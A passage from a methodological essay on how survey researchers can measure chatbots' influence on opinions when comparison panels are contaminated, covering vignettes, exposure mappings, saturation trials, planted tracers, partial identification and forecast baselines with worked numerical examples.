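AI could also change what people mean by a word. This would damage a survey more directly, because the same answer would no longer express the same opinion. There is little evidence on whether this is happening, because studies of AI vocabulary have measured how often words appear, not what people mean by them. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) gives "friend", "like" and "wall" as examples of words that took on new meanings online, and predicts that people's idea of what counts as "AI" will shift too.

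In an invented example, a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far elections in their town give voters "a real choice". Several candidates stand in each election, and everyone has one vote. Most people take "a real choice" to mean having several candidates, and the average answer is 70. Chatbots then begin to use the phrase to mean being able to rank the candidates. People who adopt this meaning answer 50, although their opinion of the town's elections hasn't changed.

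| Who has adopted the new meaning | Users' average | Panel's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Users only | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| Users and panel | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the chatbot appears to have made its users less satisfied with their elections. In the third, the gap has disappeared, but a researcher comparing the results with surveys from before chatbots would conclude that satisfaction had fallen by 20 points across the town. Nobody's satisfaction has changed in either case. A change of meaning can also hide a real change of opinion. If users had become more satisfied and answered 70 under the new meaning, their average would match the earlier surveys.

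### Checking that people are answering the same question

Survey researchers had a similar problem when comparing countries. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a check called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people described in short stories. Everyone reads the same stories, so differences in how respondents rate the characters indicate differences in how they use the scale.

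King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, even though Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated how much say imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water had. One of these people, Moses, could not vote and believed that nobody in government cared. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the imaginary people, the Mexican respondents ranked above the Chinese respondents.

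In the invented survey, respondents could also rate an imaginary town that, like their own, has several candidates and one vote per person. People with the old meaning in mind would give it 70, and those with the new one would give it 50. Both groups would rate their own town the same as the imaginary one, so comparing each person's two ratings would remove the 20-point gap between the groups.

That correction works if people differ only in how high a score they give. King and colleagues assume that the question means the same thing to everyone, which may be untrue here. Suppose the survey adds a second imaginary town, with fewer candidates but ranked ballots. People who equate choice with the number of candidates will rate the first town higher, and people who equate it with ranking will rate the second higher. No adjustment of the scale can make their answers comparable, because they are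 answering different questions. But researchers would see from the reversed order that the meaning had changed.

Vignettes work only if respondents judge themselves by the same standards as the imaginary cases and all understand the descriptions in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Neither held between countries, because respondents differed in age, sex and education. Chatbot users and non-users may well differ in age and education too, so researchers would need to test the assumptions for these groups before relying on the correction.

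Asking the same people to rate the same vignettes again can show whether their standards have shifted. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* used this check with patients and found only small changes, which suggested that their standards had stayed much the same. A panel could repeat the check every year but would have to start before the new meaning spread. Pictures could reduce the reliance on words that may be changing. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested images in place of written descriptions in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, although respondents would still have to read the question.

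A simpler check is to vary the wording. Researchers could ask a random half of the users and a random half of the panel the original question, and ask the rest separately how satisfied they are with the number of candidates and with having only one vote. If users and panel members differ by 20 points on "a real choice" but answer both specific questions similarly, the phrase has probably changed its meaning for one of the groups. Asking a few people in each group what they took "a real choice" to mean would help confirm this.

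## Measuring how much has reached the panel

To estimate how far AI has moved panel members' opinions, which their vocabulary does not show, researchers can compare members who have had a lot of second-hand exposure with members who have had little. If all of member B's friends use chatbots, none of member C's do, and the two are otherwise alike, the difference between their answers suggests how much AI influence B's friends have passed on. This comparison requires a score for each person's exposure.

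### Scoring each person's exposure

Statisticians call a rule for producing such scores an exposure mapping. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, give the general form: the rule takes a list of who received the treatment and a record of who is connected to whom, and assigns each person an exposure. For a panel member, a simple choice is the share of close contacts who use AI. If B has k close contacts, and z_j is 1 when contact j uses AI and 0 otherwise, B's score is

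x_B = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k) / k.

With one AI user among five close contacts, B scores 0.2.

Using the share of a person's contacts who use AI ignores which contacts they are, but it leaves far fewer averages to estimate. Vazquez-Bare notes that a group of ten people has 1,024 possible combinations of who is treated and who is not, so a study of 200 such groups would have only 2,000 people from whom to estimate 1,024 averages. If only the number of treated people matters, there are 20 averages to estimate. The drawback is that the share treats contacts as interchangeable, so a sister who quotes the chatbot every day counts the same as a friend who uses it for spreadsheets.

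The map may also leave out a whole route, for example by covering B's friends but not B's colleagues. Two panel members with a score of 0.2 may then have had very different exposure, because one of them works in an office full of chatbot users. Aronow and Samii show that an estimate based on such a map averages over whatever the map omits. If a lottery decides who gets AI access, comparing members who score 0.5 with members who score 0.2 still gives the effect of having more AI-using friends, averaged over the colleagues they happen to have. Without a lottery, people with many AI-using friends probably have many AI-using colleagues too, so the estimated effect of the friends also includes the colleagues' influence.

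Sävje (2021) says in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* that nobody can verify that a map is complete. He proves that a large experiment can still give accurate estimates, as long as the map's errors are not closely related from one person to the next. If each panel member hears from a different unrecorded acquaintance, the errors tend to average out. But if the lottery gives a chatbot to a newspaper columnist whom the whole panel reads, the errors are all in the same direction, and recruiting more panel members will not average them out.

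Sociable people also make measurement harder, because they are more likely to know someone who uses AI. Aronow and Samii ran a simulation on friendship data from American schools in which a tenth of pupils received a treatment, and pupils with a treated friend joined 25% more after-school activities. The true effect of having a treated friend was about half an activity per pupil. A simple comparison of pupils with and without a treated friend overstated the effect by 0.42 activities, because it ignored how the number of friends was related to both exposure and activities. Aronow and Samii correct for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to have the exposure they had. In an experiment, researchers can calculate each person's chance of exposure from the lottery that assigned the treatment and the friendship records.

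### Giving communities different shares of access

The two-stage saturation design, which Hudgens and Halloran proposed for vaccine research, uses two lotteries. Applied to AI, the first would assign each of a hundred schools a share of pupils to receive access, such as 0%, 20%, 50% or 80%, and the second would choose the pupils. Researchers use schools or villages because circles of friends overlap, and a pupil who belongs to two circles cannot be in a 20% circle and an 80% circle at once. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* gives this as a reason the design may not be feasible for sets of close contacts.

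In a community where a share p of people has access, let Y(1, p) be the average answer of people with access and Y(0, p) the average answer of people without it. Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects, and *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows how to estimate them from a saturation design.

In the running example, the no-AI baseline is 50, and the panel's 5 points of contamination might come from two sources. AI-shaped news adds 2 points for everyone, and a person's contacts add up to 6 points, in proportion to the share of them who use AI. In a community where half the people have access, non-users then average 50 + 2 + 3 = 55 and users average 62. People in a community without access still read the news, so they average 52.

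| Effect | Formula | Measured at p = 0.5 | Using the true baseline of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) | 62 − 55 = 7 | 7 |
| Indirect | Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 55 − 52 = 3 | 5 |
| Total | Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) | 62 − 52 = 10 | 12 |
| Overall | pY(1, p) + (1 − p)Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 58.5 − 52 = 6.5 | 8.5 |

The direct effect is the gap between users and non-users. Researchers can estimate it without a community that lacks access, but they can't learn anything about contamination from it. Baird and colleagues use treatment for intestinal worms to illustrate the danger. Where infection is common, treated people soon catch worms again from their neighbours, so they end up little better off than untreated people. The direct effect is close to zero, although treating everybody would work.

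The other three effects require Y(0, 0), the average in a community with no access. If that community were at its no-AI baseline, the indirect effect would equal the contamination, s, and the total effect would equal τ. In the example, the news has already moved that community's average by 2 points, so the design underestimates all three effects by 2 points.

AI influence could reach a community without access through members' friends elsewhere, as well as through the news. If a fifth of members' contacts live in places where half the people use AI, a tenth of all their contacts are users, and the community's average rises by another 0.6 points, to 52.6. Baird and colleagues assume that people influence one another only within communities, a stronger assumption for opinions than for worms. Pupils at a school with "no access" can also open a chatbot at home, and some will have used one for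 years before the study began.

In many places, researchers could not create such a community. *Designing Experiments to Measure Spillover Effects* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, mentions a Mexican programme in which a government rule guaranteed every municipality at least one treated neighbourhood. When every community contains some AI users, researchers can use the communities with the fewest as the reference. If the share of users is 30% in those communities and 60% in others, the comparison would detect 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 points of influence through contacts but miss the influence of the first 30%.

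Saturation trials on other subjects show that the design can work in the field. The 2014 paper reports one in Malawi that offered cash to girls in 88 areas and made no offers in another 88. In most of the areas with offers, a lottery decided whether a third, two thirds or all of the participating schoolgirls received one. On average, the offers had little effect on schoolgirls who didn't receive one, but that effect generally grew with the share who did. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras in which the share of households that received the programme also varied between villages.

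The share of people treated within a study can be much higher than the share treated in the community. Baird and colleagues describe a trial that sampled every fourth household and treated 80% of those, or 20% of the neighbourhood. If an AI study recruited one resident in ten and gave chatbots to half of them, the town's share of users would rise by at most 5 percentage points. Contacts would then add 0.3 points to the panel's average, too little for almost any survey to detect.

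Even a large study may be imprecise. Suppose answers on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, and 5% of their variance lies between communities. If a study surveys 50 people in each of 100 communities, with a quarter of the communities at zero access and a quarter at 50%, a formula from Baird and colleagues gives the indirect effect a standard error of about 2 points. The 95% margin of error is then almost 4 points, so the study could easily fail to distinguish a true effect of 3 points from zero. Surveying twice as many people in each community would cut the standard error only to 1.8, while doubling the number of communities would cut it to 1.4. According to the 2014 paper, the best design for measuring average effects puts between 41% and 50% of participants in communities without treatment, but these communities would be the hardest kind to find.

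### Extrapolating to no AI-using contacts

If researchers cannot find a community without access to AI, they can estimate the average answer such a community would have given. The 2014 paper proposes measuring untreated people's answers at several saturations and extending the trend to zero saturation. The same method works with the share of each panel member's contacts who use AI.

| Share of contacts using AI | Panel members' average |
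|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.2 |
| 0.5 | 55.0 |
| 0.8 | 56.8 |

The average rises by 3.6 points as the share rises by 0.6, a slope of 6. Extending the line down to a share of zero gives an average of 55 − 6 × 0.5 = 52. The researchers would conclude that contacts had moved a panel with an average share of 0.5 by 3 points. Adding those 3 points to the gap of 7 between users and the panel gives an estimate of 10 for the total effect, which is closer to the true value of 12 than the gap alone.

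The missing 2 points came from the news, which affected all panel members equally, whatever share of their contacts used AI. If the news had added 10 points instead of 2, all three averages would be 8 points higher, but the slope would still be 6 and the researchers would find only 3 points of contamination. The method estimates what people would think if none of their contacts used AI but newspapers and ministries still did.

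The method can also give wrong answers about contacts. The 2014 paper assumes that answers change in a straight line and do not jump at zero, and gives a colony of groundhogs as a counterexample. If a researcher alerts one groundhog to a predator, it warns all the others. Every untreated groundhog is then aware of the predator whether the researcher alerted one animal or fifty, so a line through those results would wrongly suggest that the colony would have been just as aware with no alert at all.

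An argument about voting could have its full effect the first time someone hears it. Suppose hearing it from one friend raises B's support from 52 to 55, and hearing it again adds nothing. Panel members will then average 55 whether the share of their contacts who use AI is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A regression of support on that share will have a slope of zero, and the researchers would conclude that contacts had no influence, although they had moved everyone by 3 points. Vazquez-Bare shows that the usual regression on the share of treated peers can even give some spillover effects negative weight. Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing the average at each share with the average among people who have no AI-using contacts, but such people are becoming rare and may be unusual in other ways.

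If access was not assigned by lottery, the slope may also reflect how people choose their friends. The same may be true of the association in the Fijian television study.

### Testing whether friends matter at all

A more modest aim is to test whether other people's AI use affects the panel at all. Sävje describes a family of randomisation tests, including one by Susan Athey, Dean Eckles and Guido Imbens (2018), that don't require a correct exposure mapping. But they do require a hypothesis precise enough to determine what some people would have answered if the lottery had turned out differently.

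In a small invented example, six panel members each bring one friend who has never used a chatbot.

1. A lottery gives three of the six friends access to a chatbot. The panel members themselves continue to abstain.
2. A month later, the researchers ask the panel members about ranked-choice voting. Those whose friends won the lottery answer 55, 56 and 58, and the others answer 50, 52 and 54. The averages differ by 4.3 points.
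3. The researchers suppose that the friends' access made no difference. Each panel member would then have given the same answer whoever had won.
4. There are 20 ways to choose three winners from six friends. The researchers recalculate the difference for each, leaving the answers as they are.
5. The actual difference turns out to be the largest of the 20. If the friends' access made no difference, a result this high would have had a 1 in 20 chance, so the test gives a p-value of 0.05.

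The calculation is possible because the researchers ran the lottery and know every way it could have turned out. When people choose whether to use AI, the data contain only the choices they made. Owusu and Avila Márquez conclude that, for this reason, researchers generally cannot test whether one person's choice was independent of everyone else's.

A high p-value would not show that the panel is free of AI influence, because the study may be too small to detect it. With 200 panel members, half of them with a friend who won access, and a standard deviation of 25, a real effect of 3 points would produce a significant result only about one time in seven. Opposite influences on different members could also cancel out in the averages.

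Adding participants cannot reveal influence that reaches both halves of the panel, such as news shaped by AI. The test measures only the effect of what the lottery changed, which here is a month of one friend's chatbot use.

Rejecting the hypothesis also doesn't show how large the effect is. Aronow and colleagues note that such methods either only test for interference or need strong assumptions to produce a range of plausible values.

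### Planting a tracer

Words such as "delve" are poor tracers partly because nobody controlled who received them from AI. Researchers could instead have a chatbot give a distinctive, harmless fact to randomly chosen users, then test whether panel members have learned it. Mapmakers have similarly drawn nonexistent streets on their maps to detect copying.

The planted fact might be an obscure detail of how medieval Venice elected its rulers. Some panel members would already know it or guess it in a quiz, so the researchers would prepare two equally obscure facts and toss a coin to decide which one to plant. If 4% of the panel recognised the planted fact and 1% recognised the other, about 3% would have picked it up since the study began. The researchers could repeat this with more pairs of facts to see how much of the difference was luck. They could also give different facts to users in different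 towns to trace where a panel member's knowledge had come from.

Researchers can use a tracer without knowing who talks to whom, so it can reveal routes that an exposure mapping omits, whether through a colleague, a neighbour or a local newsletter. It measures how often something that users learn from a chatbot reaches the panel during the study, and cannot detect anything that arrived earlier. It would also miss most influence through institutions, since an official may follow a chatbot's advice on elections without repeating anything about Venice.

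No study of AI appears to have planted a tracer in this way. The strategy in the puzzle experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues worked much like one, because people almost never found it without a machine. Aronow and Samii analyse a school experiment with another near equivalent. Researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 American middle schools for a programme against conflict among pupils, then randomly chose which eligible pupils would take part. The programme gave out wristbands that pupils could wear to show support. Almost no eligible pupil in the other schools reported wearing one, so the wristbands showed how far the programme had spread.

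Taking part raised the chance of wearing a wristband by about 30 percentage points. Among pupils who did not take part but had a friend who did, the increase was 15 to 16 points. A researcher who compared participants with their non-participating friends would have found only about half of the programme's effect. For pupils in the same schools with no participating friend, the estimate was about 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −7 to 18, so it is unclear whether the wristbands spread beyond the recorded friendships.

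The main problem with using a tracer to estimate changes in attitude is that knowing a fact about Venice expresses no attitude, whereas wearing a wristband expresses support for a cause. Suppose that 60% of users and 15% of the panel remember the planted fact, and that the chatbot has raised users' support for ranked-choice voting by 12 points. If attitudes spread at the same rate as facts, the panel's support would have risen by a quarter as much, or 3 points. But people enjoy repeating a curious fact and may avoid arguing about politics, in which case the true figure would be lower. It would be higher if listeners forgot the fact but remembered being persuaded.

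The tracer would be more informative if it were part of the argument. The chatbot could illustrate its case for ranked-choice voting with a little-known election, and the researchers could ask the panel about both the election and the voting system. Members who recognised the election would probably have heard some version of the chatbot's case. But people interested in voting would be more likely to remember the example, so a difference in opinion between members who recognised it and those who did not would not prove that the argument had persuaded anyone.

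The ethical limits are tight because a tracer is meant to reach people who have not agreed to receive it. An invented fact would be hard to correct once it had spread, because the researchers would not know whom to contact. It could also end up in newspapers or in the training data of later models. A true fact avoids most of this harm, but it should not concern health, a current election or a living person. Users can agree in advance that the chatbot will include some material for research, without learning which material, and the researchers can reveal it afterwards. A company that planted tracers in ordinary customers' conversations without asking would be secretly influencing people for research.

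### Asking panel members about their exposure

Asking panel members how much AI they encounter would be cheaper. A questionnaire could cover how many of their closest contacts use a chatbot, how often someone has quoted one to them, and whether their school or employer uses AI. But people often do not know how much they encounter, because friends and newspapers do not reliably mention AI's part in what they pass on.

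Errors in these answers can hide contamination. Suppose panel members judged their contacts' AI use as badly as the Fijian girls judged television ownership, with a correlation of only 0.36 between estimate and reality. If the errors were random, the slope in the running example would shrink from 6 to 6 × 0.36², or about 0.8. Extrapolating to zero contacts would then give 54.6 instead of 52, and the researchers would detect only 0.4 of the 3 points that contacts had added.

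A network survey reduces this error by asking the contacts themselves. In the school experiment, pupils named up to ten schoolmates with whom they had recently chosen to spend time, and the researchers counted two pupils as connected if either named the other. A panel could do the same and then ask each contact how much they used AI. But people would have to name their friends, some friends would refuse to answer, and a list of close contacts leaves out casual acquaintances. Aronow and colleagues warn that if friends of friends also influence people, a survey that records only friends can give misleading estimates of both direct and spillover effects.

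Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps establish which change came first. If B's support for ranked-choice voting rises after two of B's friends start using chatbots, but support does not rise among members whose friends have not changed their habits, the friends become a more plausible cause. Repeated interviews also compare each person with their own earlier answers, so lasting differences between sociable and solitary people matter less. They would still not detect a shared influence such as the news.

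Repeated questions can also change the people who answer them. Someone who reports every month whether anyone quoted a chatbot may start to listen for it and ask friends where their ideas come from. Reported exposure then rises even if actual exposure has not. Members may also become more sceptical of what they hear, which makes the panel less contaminated than it would have been but less like other non-users. A few may become curious and try a chatbot.

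Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for opinions before mentioning AI, and by placing questions about chatbots among others about television, podcasts and books. They can also measure it by asking a random half of the panel the AI questions every month and the other half only at the end of the year. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second then said that someone had quoted a chatbot to them in the past month, the monthly questions would account for the 15-point difference, apart from chance. If the two halves also held different opinions about ranked-choice voting, the questions would probably have influenced those too, and the half that answered only once would give the better estimate of contamination.

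## Bounding the effect when contamination cannot be measured

Exposure scores, saturation trials and tracers all miss influence that had reached the whole panel before the study began. Researchers who suspect such influence can still report the full range of values for the chatbot's effect that fit the data and a stated list of assumptions. Statisticians call this range the identified set and the approach partial identification. With few assumptions, the range is wide but hard to dispute. Each further assumption narrows the range but could be wrong.

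### Adding one assumption at a time

In the running example, chatbot users average 62 on the 0–100 scale and the panel averages 55. Assume for now that the two groups had the same no-AI baseline, which must lie between 0 and 100. If it was 100, the chatbot lowered its users' support for ranked-choice voting by 38 points, and if it was 0, the chatbot raised their support by 62. The scale alone therefore allows any effect from −38 to 62. Such a range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so it can never show whether the chatbot raised or lowered support.

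Suppose that contamination runs in the same direction as the effect on users. The gap of 7 equals the total effect minus the contamination, τ − s, so if both are positive, τ must be at least 7. But both could also be negative, for example if users lost 2 points and the panel lost 9. To exclude this, researchers must also assume that the chatbot did not lower its users' support, which they might defend with experiments in which its arguments raised support. Under both assumptions, the effect lies between 7 and 62.

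For a useful upper limit, researchers can assume that contamination is at most a fraction κ (kappa) of the total effect, with κ below 1. Since s = τ − 7,

τ − 7 ≤ κτ, so τ ≤ 7/(1 − κ).

If the panel moved at most half as far as the users, κ is 0.5 and the effect is at most 14.

| Assumptions | Total effect, τ | Contamination, s |
|---|---|---|
| Answers lie between 0 and 100 | −38 to 62 | −45 to 55 |
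| The effect is positive and contamination has the same direction | 7 to 62 | 0 to 55 |
| Contamination is also at most half the effect | 7 to 14 | 0 to 7 |

Researchers who worry about a backlash in the panel can allow contamination in either direction, up to half the size of the effect. The lower limit then becomes 7/(1 + 0.5), or about 4.7, and the upper limit stays at 14.

### Choosing κ

The upper limit rises slowly at first and then very fast, from 9.3 at κ = 0.25 to 14 at 0.5, 28 at 0.75 and 35 at 0.8. At about 0.89 it reaches 62, the limit already imposed by the scale. Sampling error grows in the same way. If the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 10, the upper limit at κ = 0.5 could be as high as 20. Choosing a low κ to get a narrow range can exclude the true effect. In the example, the panel moved 5/12 (0.42) as far as the users, so a researcher who chose 0.25 would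 report an effect of 7 to 9.3 and miss the true value of 12.

Experiments on other kinds of influence give very different values of κ. In text chats, ordinary people moved their chat partners about 0.36 times as far as an AI did. In the American school experiment, having a friend in the programme raised wristband-wearing by about half as much as taking part. In Bogotá, children outside the payment programme gained about 0.89 times as much as children in it. In the partisan-news experiment, non-watchers who talked with like-minded watchers moved about twice as far as people who watched alone, so any κ below 1 would have been too low. These figures describe people in direct contact with someone who was treated. The average for a whole panel would be lower if few members had such contact, but AI-shaped news and institutions could raise it.

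The κ assumption also becomes more misleading as contamination grows. Suppose AI-shaped news gradually lifts the panel from 55 to 60 while users stay at 62. The gap falls to 2, and at κ = 0.5 the researchers would report an effect between 2 and 4, although the true effect is still 12. Their range is narrower than before, and looks more precise, only because the panel has moved 0.83 times as far as the users. If the panel reached 62, the gap would be zero and every κ below 1 would imply that AI had no effect, so the assumption rules out in advance the case that researchers most need to detect.

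### Showing the answer under many assumptions

Researchers can avoid committing to one limit by reporting how the estimate changes as the assumptions do, which is called sensitivity analysis. They can then also drop the assumption of equal baselines. Rearranging the earlier equation for the gap gives

τ = (E − P) − (E₀ − P₀) + s.

| | s = 0 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' baseline 3 points below the panel's | 10 | 15 | 20 |
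| Equal baselines | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Users' baseline 3 points above the panel's | 4 | 9 | 14 |

In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Elizabeth Halloran developed sensitivity analyses for studies in which people affect one another and the treated and untreated groups may differ in unmeasured ways. Studies of chatbot users usually have both problems.

By the same equation, the chatbot had no effect only if the difference in baselines and a backlash in the panel together account for the whole gap. For instance, users might have been 4 points more favourable anyway while the panel moved 3 points against the idea. Someone who finds that implausible can conclude that the effect is positive without choosing a value for κ. But the table gives no reason to prefer one cell to another, so people who disagree about contamination will still disagree about the effect.

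### Past fit and a limit on total spillover

Wei's method for studies with several comparison groups uses more of the data. The researcher treats every group's contamination as unknown and does not have to decide which groups are clean.

The method first uses the years before treatment to limit how far the groups could have drifted apart for other reasons. Take the two panels from before, the office workers who trail the users by 7 points and the retired people who trail them by 10. Suppose that all three groups started level, and that before the chatbot appeared the users' yearly change in support typically differed from the office workers' by 1 point and from the retired people's by 2. The researcher assumes that, without AI, the later differences would have been at most L times as large. With L = 2, up to 2 points of the first gap and 4 points of the second may have nothing to do with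 AI, so

5 ≤ τ − s₁ ≤ 9

6 ≤ τ − s₂ ≤ 14.

Both lines still hold if τ, s₁ and s₂ all shift by the same amount, so the method also limits the total contamination. If the absolute values of the two panels' contamination add up to at most 10 points, the effect must lie between 0.5 and 16.5.

Wei also applies the limit on drift to every weighted mix of groups, because a mix can track the treated group better than any single group in it. Suppose that whenever users gained 1 point on the office workers, they lost 2 to the retired people, and vice versa. A mix of two thirds office workers and one third retired people would then have matched the users exactly, and the range would shrink to 2.5 to 14.5. In one of Wei's simulations, mixes that nearly matched the treated group cut the width of the range by 86%. However, the method makes the strong assumption that a mix that fitted perfectly in the past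 will have no error afterwards.

Wei tested the method on an Arizona law that, from January 2008, required employers to check new employees' right to work through the E-Verify system. Sarah Bohn, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael had compared Arizona with a weighted mix of other states. They estimated that the law reduced the share of residents who were Hispanic noncitizens, a stand-in for unauthorised immigrants, by 1.50 percentage points. But some migrants who avoided Arizona may have settled in the comparison states. The comparison would then have counted them twice, as a loss in Arizona and a gain elsewhere, and exaggerated the law's effect.

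Wei compared Arizona with 45 states and the District of Columbia and measured fit from yearly changes up to 2006. The budget limited the total response in those places, scaled by population, to twice the number of Hispanic noncitizens Arizona would have had without the law.

| Allowance for drift, L | 95% set for the law's effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.19 to 0.17 |
| 2 | −4.66 to 0.64 |
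| 3 | −5.13 to 1.05 |

Every set contains both positive and negative effects, including the sets Wei calculated with half and twice the budget. They all include zero and −1.50, so they neither rule out nor confirm the earlier estimate.

A stricter allowance for drift would be hard to justify. Wei treated each year before the law in turn as if the law had just begun, and calculated the L needed to cover that year's movement. The largest L needed was between 1.5 and 2.7, depending on the statistical model. An L of 1 would therefore have been too small for some years before the law, and even that value left the sign of the effect undetermined. The budget mattered less than L, since doubling it at L = 2 widened the set only from 5.30 to 5.83 points.

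A budget is harder to defend for opinions than for migration. A migrant can settle in only one state at a time, so the number of people Arizona could have driven away is a sensible limit on arrivals elsewhere. But one persuaded columnist can change thousands of minds. If researchers still assumed that the total change among a country's non-users was no larger than the total change among its users, the resulting limit would depend on how many people used chatbots. If 20% did, average contamination could be at most a quarter of the effect. If 60% did, it could be one and a half times the effect, and the only remaining upper limit would be that of the scale.

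### Forecasting the no-AI baseline

Researchers can also estimate the baseline from surveys conducted before chatbots. If support for ranked-choice voting had followed a steady trend for years, they could extend that trend to the present and compare both groups with the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 46 to 54. The effect on users is then between 62 − 54 = 8 and 62 − 46 = 16, and the contamination of the panel is between 55 − 54 = 1 and 55 − 46 = 9. The two estimates rise and fall together because both depend on the same unknown baseline.

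Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, set out when forecasts from past data can serve as the counterfactual. People must not have reacted to the treatment before it began. The process that drove their answers must have continued unchanged apart from the treatment, and past data must predict it accurately. Researchers can then estimate the average effect on users, on non-users and on the whole population, even when everyone is contaminated by an unknown amount. They cannot separate the effect of a person's own chatbot use from the effect of living among other users, because data from before chatbots contain neither.

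Celli and colleagues compared forecasts with difference-in-differences in a simulation based on the map of 3,109 American counties. In each run, 200 randomly chosen counties received an invented policy that raised their outcome by 5 points. Every county also gained 1.2 points for each treated county it bordered. The average total effect on treated counties was 5.45 points.

When the researcher knew which counties were exposed, difference-in-differences was almost unbiased and much more precise than forecasting. Celli and colleagues then supposed that the researcher counted a county as exposed only if its centre lay within 30 kilometres of a treated county's centre. This rule missed about 826 of the 928 exposed untreated counties, and difference-in-differences underestimated the effect by 0.41. A machine-learning forecast was biased by only 0.09, but its estimates varied about five times as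 much from run to run. With bias and variation combined, the typical error was about 0.42 for difference-in-differences and 0.57 for the forecast. In a single study, the two methods would have been roughly equally likely to come closer to the truth, but the forecast could miss by much more.

The forecast probably varied so much because random shocks moved all the counties together. Unlike a comparison between counties, a forecast does not subtract shared shocks. In a further simulation, the policy affected every county to some degree, which left no clean comparison group, so forecasting was the only one of these methods that Celli and colleagues could use. It again had little bias, but the researchers had designed the simulation so that the underlying process stayed stable.

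Their application to Buenos Aires is a harder test. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in July 1994, the government posted police at Jewish and Muslim institutions. An earlier study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky had found about 75% fewer car thefts on the protected blocks, and no appreciable effect one or two blocks away. Celli and colleagues used data from the months before the police arrived to forecast thefts on each of 876 blocks. The table gives the difference between actual and forecast thefts per block per month.

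| Blocks | August 1994 | September 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | −0.049 | −0.046 |
| One block away | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Two blocks away | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| Further away | +0.041 | +0.030 |
| All blocks | +0.029 | +0.022 |

Celli and colleagues conclude that the police pushed thefts from protected blocks to others, and that thefts rose overall. If so, the spillover two blocks away was larger than the effect on the protected blocks and in the opposite direction. Both the κ assumption and the same-direction assumption would have been false.

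But the forecasts may have been too low. The data began in April 1994, so the forecasts were based on less than four months of data. If thefts were rising across the city for some other reason, the forecasts would have been too low for every block. If the August forecasts were 0.041 too low everywhere, the apparent rise on the furthest blocks would vanish, the fall on protected blocks would be 0.090 instead of 0.049, and the police would have reduced thefts overall. The differences between the groups of blocks would stay the same, so comparing blocks could not reveal the error.

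### A heart trial with fewer deaths than expected

The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial shows how a forecast can fail over several years. It enrolled 12,866 American men aged 35 to 57 at high risk of heart disease. Half joined a programme to treat high blood pressure, stop smoking and lower cholesterol, and the other half went to their usual doctors. *Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* (1982) reports that after an average of seven years, 17.9 men per 1,000 in the programme and 19.3 per 1,000 in usual care had died of coronary heart disease, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

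The usual-care group had done better than the trial's designers had forecast. *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited* (Stamler, Neaton and colleagues, 2012) reports that 125 of its 6,438 men died of coronary disease and 262 of any cause, compared with 116 and 266 in the programme. If the forecast had been 200 coronary deaths in each group, an invented figure, then measured against it the programme would have prevented 84 deaths, and contamination would have prevented 75 in the usual-care group. Comparing the two groups directly shows a difference of 9 deaths.

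Contamination may be part of the explanation. The trial examined the usual-care men every year, and many of them reduced their risks without joining the programme. But preventive care was also improving across the country. To separate the two effects, researchers matched 64 usual-care men with similar men who attended the first screening but did not enter the trial. Almost four years after that screening, diastolic blood pressure had fallen by 11 points in both groups, similar numbers of men in each were taking medication for it, and cholesterol had not changed in either. Taking part in the trial seems to have added little. The comparison is small, though, and the men outside the trial may also have acted on what they learned at the screening.

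Deaths also fell short of the forecast partly because the forecast did not fit the men who enrolled. The trial screened candidates three times and excluded some on medical grounds, which left a healthier group than the designers had allowed for. Stamler and colleagues report that later work confirmed that these exclusions substantially affected mortality. They think that falling death rates from heart disease and changes made by the usual-care men probably contributed too. The evidence does not show how much of the shortfall each cause explains, so the shortfall cannot be used to measure contamination.

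A forecast for a comparison panel could go wrong in the same ways. People who agree to live without chatbots may differ from the respondents in older surveys, just as the enrolled men differed from the population used to make the forecast. National opinion may also have changed for reasons other than AI. National change is a worse problem for a study of AI than it was for the heart disease trial. A trial of 12,866 men could not have caused the national fall in heart disease, but AI may have caused part of a national change in opinion, the part the researchers want to measure.

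### Which assumptions suit opinions and values

Several years after chatbots became common, the only assumption that needs no defence is that answers fall within the limits of the scale. Assuming equal baselines is defensible if a lottery decides who abstains from chatbots. But the lottery does not undo earlier use, so members' own past conversations with chatbots also contaminate the panel.

The assumption that contamination moves non-users in the same direction as users is reasonable for practical questions that few people connect with AI, such as how long leftovers keep in the fridge. It is weaker for political questions, and weakest for questions about AI itself, where non-users may react against what they think users believe. Researchers could examine the assumption by asking panel members how they responded when someone repeated a chatbot's argument, although members can only report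 arguments they recognised as coming from a chatbot.

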